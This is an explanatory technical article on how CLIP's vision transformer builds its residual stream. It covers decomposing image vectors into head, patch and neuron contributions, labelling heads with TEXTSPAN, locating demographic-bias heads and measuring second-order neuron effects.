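# How CLIP's residual stream encodes visual concepts, and why it is used for probing and steering

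## CLIP's image encoder and why its residual stream is studied

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and other researchers have used these vectors to classify and segment images and to guide image generators. Some versions of the encoder are transformers, the architecture used in most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running sum called the residual stream. Researchers often read or change this sum at some point in the network to find out how CLIP represents colours, shapes, objects, places or written words.

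### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. Nobody sorted the images into classes by hand. A caption can mention a breed of dog, a city, an action or the words on a sign, whereas ImageNet, the standard dataset for image classification, has a fixed list of 1,000 classes.

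The model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear map into the same vector space, the joint space, where the similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. For every image i and every text j in the batch, the model computes a score

s(i, j) = k · cos(image vector i, text vector j)

where k is a learned scale factor. The loss for image i is then

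−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

The loss term for an image is small when its own caption scores much higher than the other 32,767 captions. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and the total loss is the average of the two. The method is called "contrastive" because the loss depends only on how the correct pairing compares with the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the words of the caption. That model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that ignored word order, and replacing prediction with the contrastive loss made the baseline another four times more efficient.

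The loss rewards features that help to tell captions apart, and this affects which images get similar vectors. When Radford and colleagues tried to use the joint space to find duplicate images, different objects that people would describe the same way, such as two soccer balls or two flowers of one species, had almost perfectly similar vectors. Two copies of one picture with a fine texture such as fur could have surprisingly dissimilar vectors if different software had resized them.

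Zero-shot classification uses the joint space with no further training. A researcher writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the texts, and assigns an image to the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. CLIP's best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples. The text vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier, so each class corresponds to a direction in the joint space.

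CLIP's image features contain information that zero-shot classification with class names does not use. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same model's image features, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 85.4%. On most of their datasets, zero-shot classification was 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate than such classifiers.

### One image through the vision transformer

OpenAI trained five convolutional encoders and three vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the vision transformer (ViT) shortly before, keeping it as close as possible to the transformer for text. In the variant ViT-L/14, for example, "L" stands for large, and the encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels on a side.

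An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 16 by 16 such squares, or 256 patches. Each patch consists of 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder puts a learned vector, the class token, in front of the 256 patch tokens. It then adds a learned position vector to every token, since nothing else in the architecture marks where a patch came from. CLIP also normalises the result before the first layer, a small addition to the original design. This gives Z⁰, the first state of the residual stream, which has 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

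Each of the 24 layers then makes two additions to the stream:

Ẑˡ = Zˡ⁻¹ + MSAˡ(LN(Zˡ⁻¹))

Zˡ = Ẑˡ + MLPˡ(LN(Ẑˡ))

Each attention block in ViT-L/14 uses multi-head self-attention (MSA) with 16 heads. For each token, a head computes weights over all 257 tokens that add up to one. The head multiplies every token's normalised vector by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results and adds it to the receiving token's vector. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It maps the token's 1,024 numbers to 4,096 hidden units, applies a non-linear function to each unit, and maps the result back to 1,024 numbers.

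LN is layer normalisation. For a single token vector x it computes

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many papers drop this step to keep the algebra short. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, for example, leave it out of their main equations and restore it in an appendix.

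After the last layer the encoder discards the patch tokens. It normalises the class token once more and multiplies it by a learned matrix P:

image vector = P · LN([Zᴸ]cls)

Here [Zᴸ]cls is the class token's state after the last layer, and P maps it from 1,024 dimensions to the 768 dimensions of the joint space. The contrastive loss applies only to the projected vector, not to earlier states in the encoder.

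The sizes differ between variants. Radford and colleagues give the sizes of the stream and the joint space. CLIP follows the design of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, so the number of hidden units is taken from their Base and Large models. The number of patches is calculated by division.

| Variant | Patches | Layers | Heads per layer | Stream width | Neurons per MLP block | Joint space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
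| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 576 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 768 |

Several objects in this architecture are easy to confuse because they are all vectors or entries of vectors. The stream state at layer l is the running sum for one token after that layer, and a stream coordinate is one of the state's 1,024 entries. Each block writes a vector of the same width, which is added to the running sum. A neuron is one of the 4,096 hidden units inside an MLP block. It is not part of the stream, but its activation, multiplied by a fixed vector of output weights, forms part of what the block writes. The image vector is in the joint space, outside the stream, and there is one per image instead of one per token.

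"ViT-L/14" refers to an architecture, not a particular set of weights. Gandelsman and colleagues studied models from OpenCLIP, an open re-implementation of CLIP, which were trained on the public dataset LAION-2B rather than OpenAI's data. They also number the 24 layers from 0, so their layer 23 is the last.

### The case for working on the stream, and its limits

The terms "stream", "reading" and "writing" come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every block takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another. The paper studies language models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and leaves layer normalisation out of its analysis. The additive structure also applies to CLIP because the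 update equations are the same. However, the paper's observations about how trained models use the stream come from language models and need to be checked again in CLIP.

Research on CLIP often uses four methods. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen activations to test whether a linear map can extract a given property from them. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with a fixed value such as its average over many images, to see what the model loses. Steering shifts an activation along a chosen direction during the forward pass to change the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A successful probe shows that information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as ablation or steering.

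All four can work on other parts of the network, such as neurons or the outputs of single heads. The residual stream is attractive mainly because each block adds its output to it. Suppose a researcher adds a vector δ to the class token's state after layer 12. The later layers only add further terms, so δ reaches the end of the network unchanged. Every later block also receives the altered state as input and may produce a different output, so the final state changes by δ plus all the changes in those outputs. A single edit can therefore affect everything downstream, and the researcher does not need to know which blocks use the information.

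Layer normalisation complicates this because each block receives the state after division by σ, which depends on the whole state. If an edit doubles σ, everything else in the state enters the next block at half its former size, even information unrelated to the edit. There are standard ways to simplify the algebra. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, fold the learned scale and shift into the neighbouring weight matrices. Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and σ while the model processes an image and then treat them as constants in the last normalisation, which makes the final vector an exact sum of contributions for that image. Neither step makes the network linear, because an intervention changes σ from the value recorded without the edit. The softmax that produces the attention weights and the activation function in the MLP blocks are also non-linear,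 so doubling an edit need not double its effect.

Later blocks can also remove an edit to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noted that information stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, and they saw hints of such removal in language models. Some neurons have output weights that point against their input weights, and some attention heads attend mostly to their own token and write the negative of what they read. If CLIP has similar components, they could cancel part of an intervention before it reaches the output.

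The second practical advantage is the constant width. In ViT-L/14, every token has a state of 1,024 numbers at every layer, so probes, SAEs and steering vectors can keep the same format throughout, and the same code can compare early layers with late ones. In convolutional encoders, by contrast, the number of channels and the size of the spatial grid change from stage to stage.

Although the residual stream has the same format at every layer, a direction that separates red from green objects after layer 8 may represent something else, or nothing, after layer 20. Researchers therefore have to refit their tools for each layer. The contents also differ by token type. A study that trained SAEs on CLIP's vision transformer found distinct sparsity patterns across layers and token types, according to its abstract in the publication list on Mila's *Praneet Suresh* page.

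It is safer to assume that concepts correspond to directions across many coordinates of the residual stream than to single coordinates, although a single coordinate may turn out to have a meaning in some trained model. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the architecture doesn't make individual coordinates special. If we apply the same rotation to every vector in the stream, and rotate all the weight matrices that read from it or write to it to match, the model's outputs stay the same, but each coordinate now holds a mixture of the old ones. (Layer normalisation limits this freedom slightly, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction along which all coordinates are equal.) The same is not true of neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so a rotation there would change the computation.

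People sometimes cite stability as an argument in favour of the residual stream. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found the stream "comparatively stable" across training runs, more so than attention heads, but it covers only GPT-like language models and includes no CLIP or other vision models. The researchers trained 26 configurations with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, the largest being GPT-2-small with 124 million parameters. They repeated the training from different random starting points, 50 times for each smaller configuration and 5 times for each 12-layer one.

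The comparison between heads and stream also uses two different measures. For heads, Bali and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each head's attention weights on 100 prompts and those of the best-matching head in the same layer of another run. In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. For the stream, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar and which are different. The two measures are not on the same scale, so the size of the gap between heads and stream is hard to interpret.

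CKA also ignores rotations, so two runs can get a perfect score even if every concept lies along a different direction in each. If the result held for CLIP, it would suggest that separate training runs arrange images similarly, but it would not imply that a probe or steering vector from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 works in OpenCLIP's. Both questions seem open for CLIP on this evidence.

Unlike most other vision models, CLIP needs only one normalisation and one multiplication by P to turn the class token's final state into a vector that can be compared with the vector of any phrase. Researchers can also apply P to other vectors of the same width, such as the output of one head, and look for the nearest texts. Gentile and colleagues do this with directions extracted from the weights of heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. For one direction of a head in layer 23, they find a mixture of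 phrases about red and pink.

The justification for this weakens the further a vector is from the class token's final state, because training fitted P and the normalisation before it to that state alone. A state at layer 8 only has to be useful to the blocks after it, and no part of the loss requires it to resemble the text vector of what it represents. The same holds for patch tokens at any layer, which never pass through P during training. If such a state has no clear match in text, the concept may be absent, or it may be present in a form that later layers have yet to convert into one that matches text. A clear match is more informative, but some text will always be nearest, whether or not the match is clear.

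Comparing directions with text is imperfect even at the output. Gentile and colleagues correct for a gap between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors before they match directions with phrases, and they point out that the result depends on which phrases are in the list. If the list contains only "red" and "apple", a direction that stands for a red apple may be matched to either word.

The last difficulty is that a stream state is a sum, and its terms cannot be recovered from the sum alone. If a probe detects the colour red in the class token after layer 12, the result does not show which block wrote it there, or whether one block wrote it and another amplified it. There are also far more terms than coordinates. In ViT-L/14, the MLP blocks of the first 12 layers contain 49,152 neurons, which all write into the same 1,024 coordinates, or 48 neurons per coordinate, and the attention heads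 write there as well. Elhage and colleagues made the same calculation for a 50-layer language model and concluded that the blocks must communicate in superposition, storing more signals than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", which popularized the residual stream, says the stream is likely to be "unusually challenging to interpret". For that reason, it favors tracing separate paths through the weights over studying the stream directly. Researchers who study CLIP have dealt with this difficulty in two ways. Some split the stream into the terms that add up to it, which the architecture allows without any training. Others keep the sum whole and train a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions in it.

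## Splitting the final image vector into contributions of layers, heads and patches

Gandelsman and colleagues used the residual stream's running sum to write CLIP's image vector as a sum of vectors in the joint space. They compared these vectors with text to find out what each attention head and each image patch contributes. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the image vector without passing through any later block.

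### Deriving the sum

For the class token, the two additions that each layer makes to the stream combine into

[Zˡ]cls = [Zˡ⁻¹]cls + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ is what the attention block of layer l writes to the class token and mˡ is what the MLP block writes. The same equation, one layer earlier, gives [Zˡ⁻¹]cls. Repeating the substitution down to the input gives

[Zᴸ]cls = [Z⁰]cls + Σₗ aˡ + Σₗ mˡ

For ViT-L/14, the right-hand side has 49 terms: the starting state, 24 attention outputs and 24 MLP outputs. The starting state is the same for every image, because the class token and its position vector don't change after training.

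The encoder then normalises this state and multiplies it by P. With μ and σ fixed at the values recorded for the image, and with s = √(σ² + ε), the normalisation becomes

LN(x) = (γ / s) · x − (μγ / s − β)

The factor γ / s stretches each coordinate by a known amount, and Gandelsman and colleagues merge it into P to get a new matrix P′ for that image. The second bracket is a shift that belongs to no particular block, and they divide it equally among all the attention terms. This equal division is a convention, and another division would slightly change the individual contributions but not their total. The normalisations at the input of each block need no correction, because the sum contains only the blocks' outputs.

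The next step splits each attention output by head and by token:

aˡ = Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢ Wₕ LN(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the state of token i before the layer, αᵢ is the weight that head h gives to token i when it updates the class token, and Wₕ is the head's learned matrix. Multiplying one of these terms by P′ and adding its share of the shift gives c(i, l, h), the contribution of token i through head h of layer l. ViT-L/14 has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 such contributions per image, each with the 768 dimensions of the joint space. Summing them over tokens gives one vector for each of the 384 heads, and summing them over layers and heads gives one vector for each token.

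The dot product of the image vector with a text vector equals the sum of these terms' dot products with that text vector. A similarity score therefore splits exactly into contributions from heads, patches, MLP blocks and the starting state.

### An invented example with three heads

Suppose the joint space had only two dimensions and the image vector for a photo of an apple were the sum of three heads' contributions. The text vectors, both of length 1, are (0.8, 0.6) for "apple" and (0.6, 0.8) for "tomato".

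| | Contribution | Dot product with "apple" | Dot product with "tomato" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Head B | (1, 3) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Head C | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Image vector | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Average output of head C | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Image vector after mean-ablation of head C | (4, 5) | 6.2 | 6.4 |

We divide both totals by the length of the image vector, √52 ≈ 7.21, to get cosine similarities of 1.00 for "apple" and 0.94 for "tomato". The division doesn't change the order of the two classes. Before the division, "apple" leads by 0.4, of which head A contributes 0.2, head B −0.4 and head C 0.6.

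Mean-ablation replaces head C's output for this photo with its average over many images, here (1, 1). The cosine similarities change to 0.97 and 1.00, so the prediction would now be "tomato". The contributions of heads A and B stay the same, even if they are in later layers and their inputs depend on head C's output.

Replacing a head's output with its average over images, rather than with zero, removes only what is specific to this image and keeps what the head writes for every image. If a component writes the same vector for every image, replacing its output this way changes nothing, however long that vector is.

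### Which layers have large direct effects

Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean-ablation to three OpenCLIP models, including ViT-H/14, which is larger than OpenAI's released variants. They computed the averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured zero-shot accuracy on the same images. The table gives the percent accuracy after they replaced all the MLP terms, the attention terms in which the class token attends to itself, or both with their averages.

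| Model | No ablation | Class token's own terms | All MLP terms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 69.37 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.38 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.89 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Removing the direct effects of every MLP block lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Replacing the attention outputs of all layers up to a given depth hardly changes accuracy until that depth reaches the last four layers, where accuracy falls steeply. "Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" concludes that these four layers write most of the image vector. In ViT-L/14, they are layers 20 to 23, counting from 0, and contain 64 heads.

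The other layers still matter, because the heads in layer 22 read states that 22 earlier layers have built up. The ablation does not remove this influence, since it uses the outputs that these heads produced in the normal run. If an MLP block in layer 5 adds information that a head in layer 22 later copies to the class token, the decomposition attributes that information to the head. Measuring effects that pass through later layers requires other methods. The results also depend on the use of ImageNet, because a component that separates images in ways ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not require will seem unimportant.

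### Labelling heads with TEXTSPAN

The text closest to a head's contribution for one image reveals little about the head's general role. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, TEXTSPAN, that takes a head's outputs for many images and looks for a short list of texts that accounts for most of the variation among them. If cₖ is the head's output for image k and c̄ is the average over K images, the variance that a set of texts T explains is

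V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Proj_T(cₖ − c̄)‖²

where Proj_T is the projection onto the space that the text vectors in T span. Principal component analysis (PCA) solves this problem when any direction is allowed. When the directions have to come from a fixed list there is no such formula, so TEXTSPAN picks them one at a time:

1. Project every candidate text vector onto the space that the head's outputs span.
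2. Compute the dot product of each text with each output, and choose the text whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Remove the component along the chosen text from all the outputs and all the other texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has the desired length.

Step 3 discourages the algorithm from choosing several paraphrases of one idea, because a near-synonym of a chosen text has little variation left to explain. The candidates were 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT wrote in answer to a request for general image descriptions. For ViT-L/14, some of the resulting lists have an obvious common theme:

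| Property | Head | Some of its first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Shape | Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Counting | Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
| Texture | Layer 23, head 12 | "Artwork with pointillism technique", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
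| Location | Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |

The position of the texture head is uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists the same five descriptions under head 0 of layer 22. The counting head's list mixes numbers of people with numerals, so the head may respond to written digits as well as quantities. "Location" can mean countries and regions, as in the list for head 11 of layer 21, or kinds of places, such as the subway station and home interior listed for head 2 of layer 22. Other lists are about animals, seasons or single letters.

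Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels in two ways, both of which relied on looking at example images. First, they retrieved the images for which a head's output was most similar to its descriptions. For three randomly chosen heads, the images fitted the text in most cases. They also used single heads to measure similarity between images. For one query image, a colour head returned black-and-white objects and a counting head returned images with two objects.

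CLIP reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.25% for the intact model, when the output of each of the 64 late heads was replaced with its projection onto the head's 60 descriptions and everything else was mean-ablated. At every list length from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors.

Reducing a head's outputs from 768 dimensions to 60 can discard very little. A head in ViT-L/14 computes 64 numbers (1,024 divided by 16 heads) before its output matrix maps them into the residual stream, so its outputs can vary in only about 64 directions. Sixty descriptions can cover nearly all of these directions, whatever the texts mean. The advantage over random vectors is therefore better evidence that the labels fit the heads than the 72.77% itself.

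### Tracing the image vector to patches

Summing the contributions by token shows where in the image a similarity score comes from. For a given text, Gandelsman and colleagues take the dot product of each patch token's total contribution with the text vector and arrange the results on the patch grid as a heatmap. They leave out the class token's own terms, whose removal had reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

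They tested the heatmaps on ImageNet-segmentation, which has 4,276 validation images in which people have outlined the object. For each image, they computed the heatmap for a sentence with the class name, subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, and applied a threshold to separate object from background. One of their measures was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover. They compared their method with other ways of producing heatmaps from a trained model, including one by Chefer, Gur and Wolf from 2021.

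| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

This result is informative because the derivation does not guarantee it. By layer 20, a patch token has taken in information from other tokens through 20 rounds of attention, so its vector could describe something elsewhere in the image. The overlap with human outlines suggests that much of the information the late heads take from a position still concerns the patch there. However, the test only covers separating one object from its background when the class is known, and an mIoU of 54.50 means that many pixels are misclassified.

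Keeping the contributions of heads and tokens separate gives a heatmap over the image for each of a head's descriptions. For instance, head 13 of layer 22 has mostly geographical descriptions. For a picture with the Eiffel Tower, its strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to it. This makes the description more credible for that picture, since the head could instead have responded to the sky or the style of the photograph.

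### Heads without a single role

The heads in the table above are selected examples. Gandelsman and colleagues also published the first five descriptions for each of the 64 late heads, and many of these lists have no clear theme. The list for head 6 of layer 21 includes Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer and a sunrise in the countryside. The researchers suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a role only in combination.

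One property can also be spread over several heads. Colours dominate the lists for heads 0 and 9 in layer 21 and heads 10 and 11 in layer 22, so ablating one of these heads leaves other colour heads in place.

The labels also depend on the pool of sentences. After seeing the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds they had noticed, such as more colours and more letters. These additions give TEXTSPAN finer choices for these properties, but they also make it easier for a head to get five colours in a row. With a pool of 28,767 sentences about the ImageNet classes, shorter lists reached higher accuracy. With 60 descriptions, the two pools gave similar results, so accuracy can stay about the same while the wording, and therefore the label, changes.

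The pattern also varies between models. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applies TEXTSPAN to several variants, uses ChatGPT to name the property shared by each head's descriptions, and scores how entangled each model's heads are. With OpenAI's weights, the largest model, ViT-L/14, was the least entangled at 0.359, compared with 0.437 for ViT-B/32 and 0.50 for ViT-B/16. Training data seem to matter about as much as size, since a ViT-B/32 trained on another dataset, DataComp, scored 0.52.

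Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, propose a measure for single heads, which they call concept entropy. They ran TEXTSPAN on the last four layers of ViT-B/16, which they number 9 to 12. A language model turned the resulting phrases into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 12 groups, such as location, text, animal and emotion. Ma and colleagues kept five of them as core attributes: colour, shape, texture, object and location. Each phrase of a head goes to the nearest cluster. If p(j) is the share of the head's phrases in cluster j, the concept entropy is

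H = −Σⱼ p(j) log₂ p(j)

A head's entropy is 0 when all its phrases belong to one cluster and 1 when they divide equally between two. Ma and colleagues call heads with low entropy attribute heads, those with high entropy generalization heads, and those in between mixed heads.

The measure is limited by the phrases it relies on. A high value may mean that a head serves many purposes, or that the pool had no good description of what it does. A low value doesn't guarantee that a head represents one clear concept. The phrases for the shape head (layer 12, head 5) include an octagon and a scalene triangle, but also polka dots and a herringbone pattern, which could equally be called textures.

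Ma and colleagues used the roles to adapt CLIP to new classification tasks. They added trainable tokens for the five attributes to the late layers and set attention masks according to each head's role. A colour head can read the colour token but no other attribute token, and generalization heads can read none of them. On 11 datasets, they trained on some of the classes and tested on both those and the unseen ones. Role-based masks gave an average accuracy of 85.94% on the trained classes and 79.73% on the unseen ones. Letting every head read every token gave 85.31% and 76.98%, and blocking all the heads from reading the attribute tokens gave 81.25% and 80.12%. Role-based masks offered the best balance between trained and unseen classes. But both alternatives treat all late heads alike, so the gain might come from blocking some of the heads, regardless of their roles. Assigning the same masks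 to heads at random would test this.

### Principal directions within a head

A head's output can contain several signals, which a single label for the head hides. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) studied the geometry of head outputs on 80,000 ImageNet images, using CLIP and other Large vision transformers. They counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of a head's variance and compared this with an estimate of dimensionality that allows for curved surfaces. The number of components kept rising through the network, while the estimated dimensionality peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The growing gap suggests that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces, which take many straight directions to cover. The first component explained about half of the variance in early layers and about 10% in late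 ones.

TEXTSPAN describes a head's outputs using only linear directions. Basile and colleagues showed that it is nearly identical to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a known signal-processing method. They then tested whether its descriptions simply reflect each head's first principal component. For the heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, they matched that component alone with five descriptions from the same pool and compared these with TEXTSPAN's. The two lists were almost the same for head 8 of layer 22, whose descriptions include letters. They differed considerably for other heads, so the roles of those heads seem to be spread over several components.

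ResiDual, the method from Basile and colleagues, expresses a head's output as a combination of its principal directions, multiplies each direction by a weight fitted to the task, and sums the results. This amplifies directions that help separate the classes and shrinks the rest, without changing the model's original weights. Basile and colleagues report accuracy on a level with fine-tuning across 70 combinations of 7 models and 10 datasets. ResiDual needs up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and about 100 times fewer than a trained linear map at the output. The success of such light reweighting indicates that the late heads already contain the information many tasks need. Like a linear probe, ResiDual can't show that the unmodified model uses these directions in the same proportions.

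The link to matching pursuit also lets a researcher start from a concept and look for heads. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) restricts the candidate directions to words for one concept and ranks heads by how much of their variance these words explain. This gives every head a score for the concept, which a list of top descriptions does not provide. The paper applies the method to models that generate text. In Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of the eight heads with the highest scores for country names made answers that name a country noticeably worse and harmed other answers less. Reversing randomly chosen heads had no significant effect.

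### Demographic bias by head

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used the decomposition to look for heads that make CLIP's answers depend on a person's gender or age. They studied OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 on 25,416 images from FACET, a dataset of people labelled by profession, gender and age group. The model chose the correct profession from a list of 42 for 64.30% of the images. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

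For each head and profession, they averaged the head's output over all images of that profession and compared the average with text vectors for the profession and for demographic groups. A head became a candidate if its average matched one demographic group clearly better than the others and was also somewhat similar to the profession. As a second source of evidence, they added demographic and occupational phrases to the pool of about 3,500 general descriptions from which TEXTSPAN selects. Finally, they mean-ablated the candidates' direct effects.

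Cramér's V measured bias. It is 0 if the predictions are independent of gender within a profession and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. Four heads from layers 21 to 23 were identified as gender heads. The control replaced four random heads from the same layers and was repeated ten times.

| Mean-ablated heads | Accuracy | Cramér's V for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
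| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

The overall reduction is about 5% of the original value, but V fell much more for doctors, from 0.399 to 0.212. Most of that drop came from head 4 of layer 23. Ablating this head alone raised the share of female doctors that the model recognised as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%.

Gandelsman and colleagues had published descriptions of the heads in a ViT-L/14 trained on the same data, and these fit some of these heads better than others. The top descriptions for head 2 of layer 21 include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". The descriptions for head 14 of layer 22 include silver, white, and light and shadow, and ablating that head alone did not reduce the bias for doctors. It may have passed the selection despite having little to do with gender.

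The way Yasser and colleagues chose the heads makes this plausible. They tried 2,400 combinations of the two thresholds for candidates and kept the one with the lowest V that did not reduce accuracy, measured on the same images as the final result. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and point to the random control. But the random sets were not selected this way, so part of the difference in the overall figures may come from the search. The large effect of a single head on doctors is harder to explain this way.

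The procedure found three candidate heads for age, but ablating them only reduced V from 0.224 to 0.222. Age may be spread over more heads, or the age-related text vectors may be poor indicators of it. One of the gender heads, head 4 of layer 23, was also among these candidates, which suggests that it responds to more aspects of people's appearance than gender. Ablating the gender heads also lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points, because the model had recognised many nurses partly by their gender and mean-ablation removed that cue.

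## Neurons and weights that act through later attention layers

The image encoder of ViT-B/32 has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons. We learn little about the neurons from the decomposition into direct effects, because the MLP terms hardly affected accuracy. If the neurons matter, most of their influence has to pass through later blocks.

### Why the usual measurements miss neurons

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that the direct effects of the MLP blocks are close to constant across images. These effects therefore cannot explain why CLIP represents two images differently. A neuron has a direct effect only through its activation on the class token. Its response to a patch showing a wheel, for example, reaches the image vector only when a later attention layer carries it to the class token.

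The alternative is ordinary ablation, which runs the remaining layers on the altered stream. The resulting change in the image vector is the neuron's indirect effect, and it covers every path from the neuron to the output. However, many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so when one is ablated, the others can make up for it. Later layers may also compensate for the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair.

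The evidence for self-repair comes mostly from language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed the output of an attention layer and found that another attention layer increased its effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the recovery to layer normalisation, which enlarges the rest of the state when a component's output is missing, and part to neurons in the last MLP block. In one model, the 1,000 neurons that responded most accounted for only about half of the change in that block.

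*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether the network reacts to ablation at all, and reports that the opposing components already counteract each other in the intact model. Suppose a later head normally writes the opposite of what an earlier head wrote. Removing the earlier head also shrinks the later head's opposing output, so the total effect is smaller than expected even though no component has taken over the missing function. All three studies concern language models, so they make self-repair in CLIP plausible but don't establish it.

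### Deriving the second-order effect

Gandelsman and colleagues follow a neuron's output through the later attention heads and ignore all other paths. Let pᵢ be the neuron's activation on token i, and w its fixed vector of output weights. The neuron adds pᵢw to the token's state in the residual stream. A later head that gives token i the attention weight αᵢ and has the matrix W carries αᵢW(pᵢw) of this to the class token. Multiplying by P and summing over all later layers l′, their heads h and all tokens i gives the second-order effect:

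φ = Σₗ′ Σₕ Σᵢ (pᵢ αᵢ) (P W w)

The first bracket depends on the image and is large when the neuron is active on a patch that the head attends to. The second bracket is a vector that depends only on the trained weights, and each later head has its own. Counting layers from 0, a neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 has 24 later heads, 12 each in layers 10 and 11. The image determines how much each of these 24 vectors contributes to the sum.

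The same neuron can push the image vector in different directions in different images, as an invented example shows. Suppose the joint space has two dimensions and a neuron has an activation of 5 on one patch and 0 on all others. The weights of one later head turn w into (3, 0), and those of another turn it into (0, 2). If the heads give the patch attention weights of 0.4 and 0.1, the second-order effect is 5 × 0.4 × (3, 0) + 5 × 0.1 × (0, 2) = (6, 1). In a second image with the same activation but attention weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the effect is (3, 4). The direction would vary less if one head dominated or the heads' fixed vectors were similar.

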